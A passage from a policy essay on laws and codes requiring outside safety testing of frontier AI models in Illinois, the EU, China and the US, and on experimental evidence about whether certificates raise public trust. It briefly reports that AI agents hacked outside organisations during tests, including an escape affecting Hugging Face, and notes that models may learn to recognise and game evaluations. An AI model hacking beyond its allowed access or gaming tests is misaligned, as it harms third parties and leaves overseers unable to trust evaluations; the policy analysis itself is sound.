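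The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, and must assess the company's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, a law firm's monthly report from Washington, summarise the requirement more broadly, as an audit of frontier models.

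The audit could still make a promise of outside testing enforceable. If a company commits in its framework to six weeks of outside testing for every major model, the auditor has to check whether the company kept that commitment, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it didn't.

The company must give the auditor access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published. It may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not a finding just because it is embarrassing. It must describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general, who enforces the law, is entitled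 to only the redacted report and so might not see what the company removed.

The rules on independence are less detailed. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Illinois doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or require repeat checks of their audits. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator funded partly by donations from a developer's employees, such as Transluce, could audit that developer.

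Latham & Watkins expect few organisations to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. According to The X Radio, lawmakers postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, and they clarified what qualifications auditors need and how company secrets are protected after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others.

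Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries cover a period that a test just before release would miss, but the company makes the assessment itself and the public can't obtain the summary. From January 2027, large developers must also register and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. They must give names, addresses, owners and contacts on the form. Although registration resembles a licence, the agency doesn't judge whether a model is safe.

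### Outside evaluators in the European code

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it, so a developer could use its own staff.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI, fills in the details. As Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.5 and the appendix before it, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

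- The developer has already shown that the model is about as safe as a comparable one.
- The developer made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

These evaluations are part of the risk assessment that a signatory completes before putting the model on the European market. The Code therefore comes closer than anything else in Western law to requiring outside testing before release. A company could still launch in America first and finish the European assessment later.

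Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since evaluators are scarce and minor updates may not need outside testing. But the developer alone makes the initial judgement on similarity, and it also sets the terms it offers evaluators. An evaluator might turn down a job that allowed only four days and gave the developer control over publication, and the developer could then report that nobody was available.

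The Code's wording on outside testing changed considerably during drafting. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a first draft in which signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code kept outside assessment as the default and added the exemption for comparably safe models. It did not define "appropriate" access, an omission that Charnock and colleagues criticize.

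A larger gap is that developers don't have to sign the Code. CSET describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that hasn't signed could argue that good internal tests satisfy Article 55, and the Commission would then have to decide whether they do.

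### Europe's first enforcement

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) explains these powers article by article. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its sale. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission picks independent experts.

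An evaluation under these powers would be a compulsory outside test by an evaluator the developer didn't choose. But it happens only if the Commission orders it, and developers can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

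These cases will test how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. However, the Code describes evaluation as integral to a model's whole lifecycle, which suggests that at least its signatories accepted some duties before release. If the lawyers are right, a developer could fully comply with the Code's rule on outside evaluators and face no penalty under the Act for an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face.

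Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed. Signatories of an open letter described in the same newsletter urged the Commission to go further if necessary, with evaluations, market removal and fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify.

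That capacity is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. The unit can investigate a few serious cases but couldn't thoroughly test every major model. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it learn of incidents sooner.

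### Assessment and filing in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under them, a company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a company must complete the filing before launching a public chatbot. Research models and internal tools are exempt if the company doesn't offer them to the public.

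A technical standard first issued in 2024 lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It may do this assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Officials can also test the model. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were asking companies' models large batches of questions as part of a mandatory review.

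Chinese developers therefore face a government test before launch that American developers don't, and a dissatisfied official can keep a product off the market. But most of the 31 risks concern what a model tells its users, such as political content, discrimination or infringement of other people's rights. A chatbot could pass and still be able to seriously help an attacker carry out a cyberattack. The process is also largely closed to the public. The 2026 safety index found no public sign of outside evaluation for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's flagship models, though both companies offer public chatbots that fall under these rules.

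### Bills and plans

The most detailed American proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Zweifel-Keegan explains that licensed "independent verification organisations" would audit large developers twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would oversee the auditors but wouldn't approve models.

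Twice-yearly audits might not coincide with releases. If a developer released a model the day after an audit ended, almost six months could pass before the next one. The draft also differs from the state laws in shielding auditors from some liability. For three years, it would override state laws on AI model development. The sponsors had not formally introduced it by 8 July, according to Hecht and colleagues.

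An Illinois state agency can designate a federal standard if its rules are at least as strict as the state's and include independent audits. A developer that meets the designated standard then counts as complying with Illinois law. The voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order wouldn't qualify because it doesn't require an audit.

Two California bills address who may carry out assessments. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported in June that the sponsors were amending the two bills, both still proposals, to work together and share common standards for independent assessors.

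Anthropic has produced two different federal plans. In October, Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic then agreed to rewrite that wording.

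In November, Dario Amodei outlined a considerably stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these American plans, only this one would directly address the danger from internal use by requiring a delay. But the outline lacks the definitions and exceptions that, as the European drafts showed, determine how much a law requires.

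Australia's government has proposed a law that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. Parliament had not passed it by November, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). A duty to allow evaluation could mean a test before every release or an occasional inspection, depending on the final text.

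### What a law adds to a promise

The most obvious addition is a penalty that the developer can't escape by changing its mind. Whether the penalty deters the developer depends largely on its size. The maximum first fine in Illinois is $1 million, which equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that makes $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same developer would be $600 million. Under the federal draft, a violation that lasted six weeks could cost $42 million. If releasing a model six weeks early were worth $15 million, a guaranteed $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer, but the other two could, even if the chance of detection were fairly low.

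A law can also impose the same burden on rivals, so a careful developer loses less by waiting for a test. This is perhaps the best argument for a mandate, since companies cite competition when they weaken their promises. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and leave ordinary people with the costs, according to the Daily Herald. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common model is emerging among the states. Dougherty reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. At that share, few large developers could afford to avoid all three.

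The law burdens developers equally only where it sets a firm requirement. Illinois makes every large developer pay for an audit, but each writes its own framework, so a company that promises six weeks of outside testing and one that promises none could both pass. In Europe, Meta can avoid the Code's rule on outside evaluators by not signing.

Legal requirements are also more durable than voluntary promises, because a developer can't repeal a statute. But the American laws again protect less than they seem to. In Illinois, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could drop a promise of outside testing, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. The developer would still have to be audited, but the auditor would no longer have that promise to check. The notice period suggested earlier for voluntary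 promises would close this gap.

A mandate may also help create the evaluators it needs. interface argued that outside assessment by default would give new organisations enough certainty to enter the market. An evaluator can hire and train staff more confidently if the law guarantees demand next year than if its work depends on invitations from developers. The delay to 2028 in Illinois is useful for the same reason, provided prospective auditors use the time to prepare.

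### What a mandate can cost

The usual objection is that companies will do whatever satisfies the auditor, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Laws that enforce a company's own framework make this worse by penalising precise promises. In Illinois, a developer that promises six weeks of outside testing and provides five has broken the law, while one that promises testing "as appropriate" and provides none may not have. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum, such as one outside evaluation of each developer's most capable model before release.

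A fixed legal minimum for testing could become outdated, because the science of testing is still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. If a statute named particular tests, developers might still be running them years after models had learned to recognise them. A law, like a voluntary commitment, should therefore set the terms of evaluators' access and let them choose the tests.

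Delay is another drawback of testing. Suppose a developer makes six substantial updates a year and each must wait six weeks for a test of the finished version. If the tests don't overlap, the developer would spend 36 weeks of the year waiting, and customers would wait longer for improvements that might include better safeguards. This is a good reason to exempt minor updates. It is a much weaker argument against testing a developer's one or two most capable new models, because six weeks is a short wait if the harm could be catastrophic.

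Critics also worry that compliance costs will protect large companies from new competitors. A $1 million audit would cost a company just over the American revenue threshold 0.2% of its revenue, and a start-up with revenue of $5 million 20%. The American laws exempt the start-up. The European threshold is based on computing power, so it can cover smaller companies, though any company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford an evaluator.

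The charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, is harder to dismiss. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Anthropic would plainly benefit from rules that require its rivals to do what it already does. But it would have to follow those rules too, and critics called its leaked October bill too weak. Legislators need developers' technical knowledge to write workable rules, but they can limit developers' influence by publishing the amendments companies propose and by also taking advice from evaluators and outside researchers.

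Liability shields pose a similar dilemma. If victims could sue an auditor for every danger it missed, the auditor might refuse the work or charge far more, and the field can't spare many auditors. But a shield removes one reason to be careful. Suppose a more thorough audit costs an extra $200,000 and cuts the chance of missing a serious flaw from 10% to 5%. If a missed flaw would cost the auditor $10 million in damages, the extra work saves it $500,000 on average, which is more than the work costs. With complete immunity, the extra work saves it nothing, and its only reasons to be thorough are its conscience, its reputation and the risk of losing its licence.

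Shielding the developer from lawsuits is riskier still, because the developer controls the model and knows the most about it. If a certificate gave that protection, the developer would have a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier and little reason to do more than the certificate required. A narrower rule could protect an auditor that followed its published methods and recorded what it couldn't examine, but leave it liable for gross carelessness. The developer would remain responsible for harm its model caused, whatever the auditor concluded.

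## Does outside testing raise trust in developers?

Americans overwhelmingly say they want outsiders to test AI models before release, but it is much less clear whether such testing makes them trust developers more. A certificate considerably increased people's trust in an AI product in some experiments and made no difference in others. No published experiment appears to have varied whether a developer's promise of testing was binding.

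### Stated trust, reliance and good reasons

A hospital manager who reads that outsiders will test a developer's next model may tell a pollster that she trusts the developer. She may also let the model draft letters to patients and no longer read every letter before it goes out. Whether she has good reason to rely on the model is a separate question, which depends on how well it works and what she knows about it.

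A commitment can change what people say and do on the day the developer announces it, before any evaluator has seen the model. If breaking the promise would seriously hurt the developer, people learn something about its intentions. They learn almost nothing from a promise to test "as appropriate", but it may reassure them just as much.

People can also report less trust in an AI system and still be influenced by it about as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three labels. Telling people that the system was sycophantic lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11, but had little effect on how much its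 advice swayed them.

Just Capital, a research organisation that surveys Americans about business, found that 78% of people who use AI every day support slowing or pausing its development so that each release can be evaluated more carefully. Many frequent users are evidently dissatisfied with how companies check AI.

Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often. Researchers using this definition could observe behavior instead of relying on what people say. They could record, for example, whether someone verifies a chatbot's answers or looks up how regulators audited it. Surveys seldom measure such behavior.

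### Whom the public wants to test AI

In 2025, Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of US adults who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could evidently choose more than one answer, so many may want outside testing in addition to a company's own.

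Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. Of those surveyed, 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 53% strongly supported it. In addition, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system.

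These figures probably make opinion look firmer than it is. The published results on outside review show only answers for or against, but when Verasight let people say they were unsure, a third or more did. When it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Verasight ran the survey about a week after the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so some answers may reflect views of that dispute.

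Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict regulation, technology companies ranked fourth among the bodies that people wanted to determine the development of advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

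Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Trust fell while more developers were inviting outside testers. But this is weak evidence about how testing affects trust, because the question covered every business that uses AI, and most people have probably never heard of testers such as METR or CAISI.

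Trust in government testers may depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. A certificate from a state institute might therefore reassure people more in Southeast Asia than in North America or Europe.

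### What certificates do in experiments

The clearest evidence that certificates reassure people comes from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applicants. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation. The third experiment added systems for university admissions and for recommending music and television series.

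*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much an adviser should invest for them. One group had a human adviser. The other groups had an AI adviser with no quality check, a certificate from TÜV (a German testing organisation known for inspecting cars), or a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences.

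| Experiment | Participants | Effect on stated trust | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Up 0.84 to 0.95 on a 7-point scale | Intention to use up 1.10 points |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Up 1.53 to 2.63 points | Intention to use up 2.21 to 2.46 points |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 people, chosen to resemble the UK population | Up 0.77 to 0.99 points | Intention to use up 0.55 points |
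| Tausch and colleagues | 392 people with an AI adviser | Down 0.10 to 0.12 on a 5-point scale, not significant | Imagined investment up €2,800 to €4,300, not significant |

In the first group of experiments, the largest sample produced the smallest effect on people's intention to use the system. All the systems were imaginary, so nobody had to act on that intention. The label also raised trust in the system's benevolence and integrity, which experts can't certify. Participants measured these qualities by rating statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being."

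In the investment experiment, the median sum was €65,000 with the mathematically proven adviser and €50,000 with the unchecked one. The amounts varied so much within each group that this difference could easily be chance. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, but it didn't make them trust it more.

Differences in wording may explain the conflict. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Participants in the other experiments read only that the label meant a system met established criteria for trustworthiness. If so, honestly stating a test's limits may remove much of the reassurance that a developer hopes to get from the test. However, the experiments also differed in their products, samples and measures.

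Another possible reason is who issued the certificate. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted a seal for mathematical verification, which was the kind they understood least. The public could likewise strongly support outside testing while understanding very little about what the tests cover.

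A certificate may also raise trust in the product more than in the company. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. Better ratings raised people's trust in the products and the price they thought the products were worth, but didn't change their opinion of the brand. Similarly, a certificate could persuade customers that a frontier developer's model is safe without making them trust the developer's next decision.

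Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling one. This conflicts with the argument that buyers assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. But in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people trusted an unlabelled system less if they had also seen a labelled one. Developers that refuse outside testing may therefore lose little trust until the public can compare them with a rival that accepted it.

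Later events can affect trust far more than any certificate. After people had chosen their investments, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of gains trusted the adviser 1.25 standard deviations more, even though the researchers had said that market conditions were partly responsible. A careless but lucky developer could therefore earn more trust than a careful one that has had an accident.

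### A missing experiment on binding promises

These experiments all tested labels on finished products, so they don't show how people respond when a developer promises a test in advance, or whether people notice what happens if the developer breaks the promise.

A useful experiment would describe the same developer and the same planned test to all participants. Some would read that the company intended to publish the result, and others would read that it would forfeit a large deposit if it didn't publish. The researchers could measure stated trust and how often people checked the model's answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the effect of the sycophancy warnings, they would need about 700 people in each group.

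If people responded equally to binding and non-binding promises of outside testing, a developer would gain no extra public trust by binding itself. Any reward for doing so would have to come from regulators, insurers and large customers, who can read the terms.

### Do voluntary tests make regulators more lenient?

Companies may regulate themselves partly to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a response to citizens who must spend time and money to campaign for a law. An industry can improve its conduct just enough to make the campaign not worth the effort, and both sides may benefit by avoiding the expense of a political fight. In the paper's data on American factories, toxic emissions fell faster where more people belonged to conservation groups, which is consistent with companies responding to political threats.

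*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials were told about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' desire for stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments concerned pollution, but they suggest that a joint promise by all the leading AI developers could do more to discourage legislation than a promise by one of them.

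Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made such a promise in a White House accord in September 2026. President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also said that the models' complexity made it very hard for outsiders to examine them, even though the accord calls for independent audits.

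Duball describes the accord as a stopgap until federal legislation passes. But Trump already opposed such legislation, and Congress was at an impasse, with the Speaker of the House calling consensus "elusive". The accord may have made it easier to do nothing, but there is no good evidence that a law would have passed without it.

Three American states have since passed laws requiring the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. These laws keep the main weakness of the voluntary system, because companies can still decide how much outside testing to promise. In Europe, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had volunteered documents.

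### The critique of auditing

Some scholars doubt that more checking increases trust or improves conduct. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made this argument in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), after audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch everything a large organisation does, so they usually examine its systems of control instead. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want. It may then carry on as before, or neglect valuable work that is hard to document.

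Power also noticed that scandals rarely discredit auditing. When auditors miss a fraud, people tend to demand more audits. Auditing also doesn't remove the need for trust, because the public must then trust the auditors, and someone may propose another body to check them. The yearly audit in Illinois closely fits his description, since it covers internal controls but need not include a test of any model.

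In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether there was a crisis of trust, noting that people who told pollsters they distrusted a profession often kept using its services. She thought targets and paperwork had distracted professionals from their real work without making the public more trusting. She also doubted that transparency alone would help much, because people who know that everyone will read their reports may write more evasively.

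O'Neill argues that people need to be able to trust the reliable and refuse to trust the unreliable. She considers more trust the wrong goal because trusting a dishonest person is a mistake. She later suggested that institutions could help by making themselves vulnerable to those who depend on them, as a shop does when it promises refunds. This is an argument for binding commitments, since a developer that would forfeit a deposit for hiding a bad result gives people a better reason to believe it than one that only publishes more documents.

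Brundage and colleagues agree that transparency alone isn't enough, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They propose letting experts examine it and publish conclusions that others can use, though they worry that these reviews could become a "checkbox exercise".

This reply assumes that a layperson can tell which experts deserve trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote that a layperson who can't judge an expert's reasoning can still look at the expert's credentials, past record and financial interests, and at whether other experts agree. Few people could check METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but anyone can understand that METR took no payment for the work and publicly disagreed with Anthropic's wording. Both are reasons to take its other conclusions more seriously.

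Goldman's method answers O'Neill's concern better than it answers Power's. AI evaluators have short records, and agreement between them is less convincing if they share methods or depend on the same companies for access. But the public doesn't have to judge every evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems and to settle whether insurance must cover AI risks. Procurement officers and insurers can hire people to read full audit reports. If an insurer charges one developer twice as much as another, customers learn something about their relative risk without needing to understand the tests.

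### How a weak test can mislead

A weak test does harm when people mistake it for a strong one, but not when they know it is weak and give it little weight. In the earlier example, the probability that the model was safe was 0.7 before any test. A pass on the better test raised it to 0.917, while a pass on the weak one raised it only to 0.711. People who mistake the weak test for the better one will therefore settle on 0.917, which is much further from 0.711 than the 0.7 they would have kept without any test.

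Tausch and colleagues cite research by Houston and Taylor on WebTrust, an early internet seal covering an online shop's business practices and security. Shoppers mistook it for a sign that the shop's products were good. "Independently tested" could mislead people in the same way if the evaluator tested only whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

A weak test can also do harm by making people less careful. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certifying an AI system raised trust scores from 3.19 to 3.53 before anyone used it and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered much more than the certificate. Certified systems that performed badly also caused greater disappointment, but certification helped people follow correct advice from an unreliable system.

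Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and customers' own checks catch 40% of the unsafe ones. Customers then use 180 unsafe models. A weak outside test keeps 30 of the 300 off the market, but customers check less carefully and catch only 20% of the remaining 270. They now use 216 unsafe models, more than before, even though the test worked as designed. In this example, the test reduces harm only if customers still catch more than a third of the unsafe models that pass.

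Incomplete information can still help people choose better AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people three kinds of task and let them delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One group saw each system's accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of its data. They delegated no more often than people who saw neither score, but they chose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

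When Erlei and colleagues showed people both scores, the more complete information led participants to avoid the poor systems. But they still relied on AI too little, delegating only about 58% of decisions even though the good systems were right 90% of the time, so they earned about a fifth less than they could have.

The accuracy scores in this experiment were true, and people could use them to compare systems. When a developer announces only that outsiders have tested its model, people can't make that kind of comparison. If developers published the same few facts about every test, including which dangers the evaluator couldn't examine, customers could prefer the better-tested model without having to trust the whole industry more.
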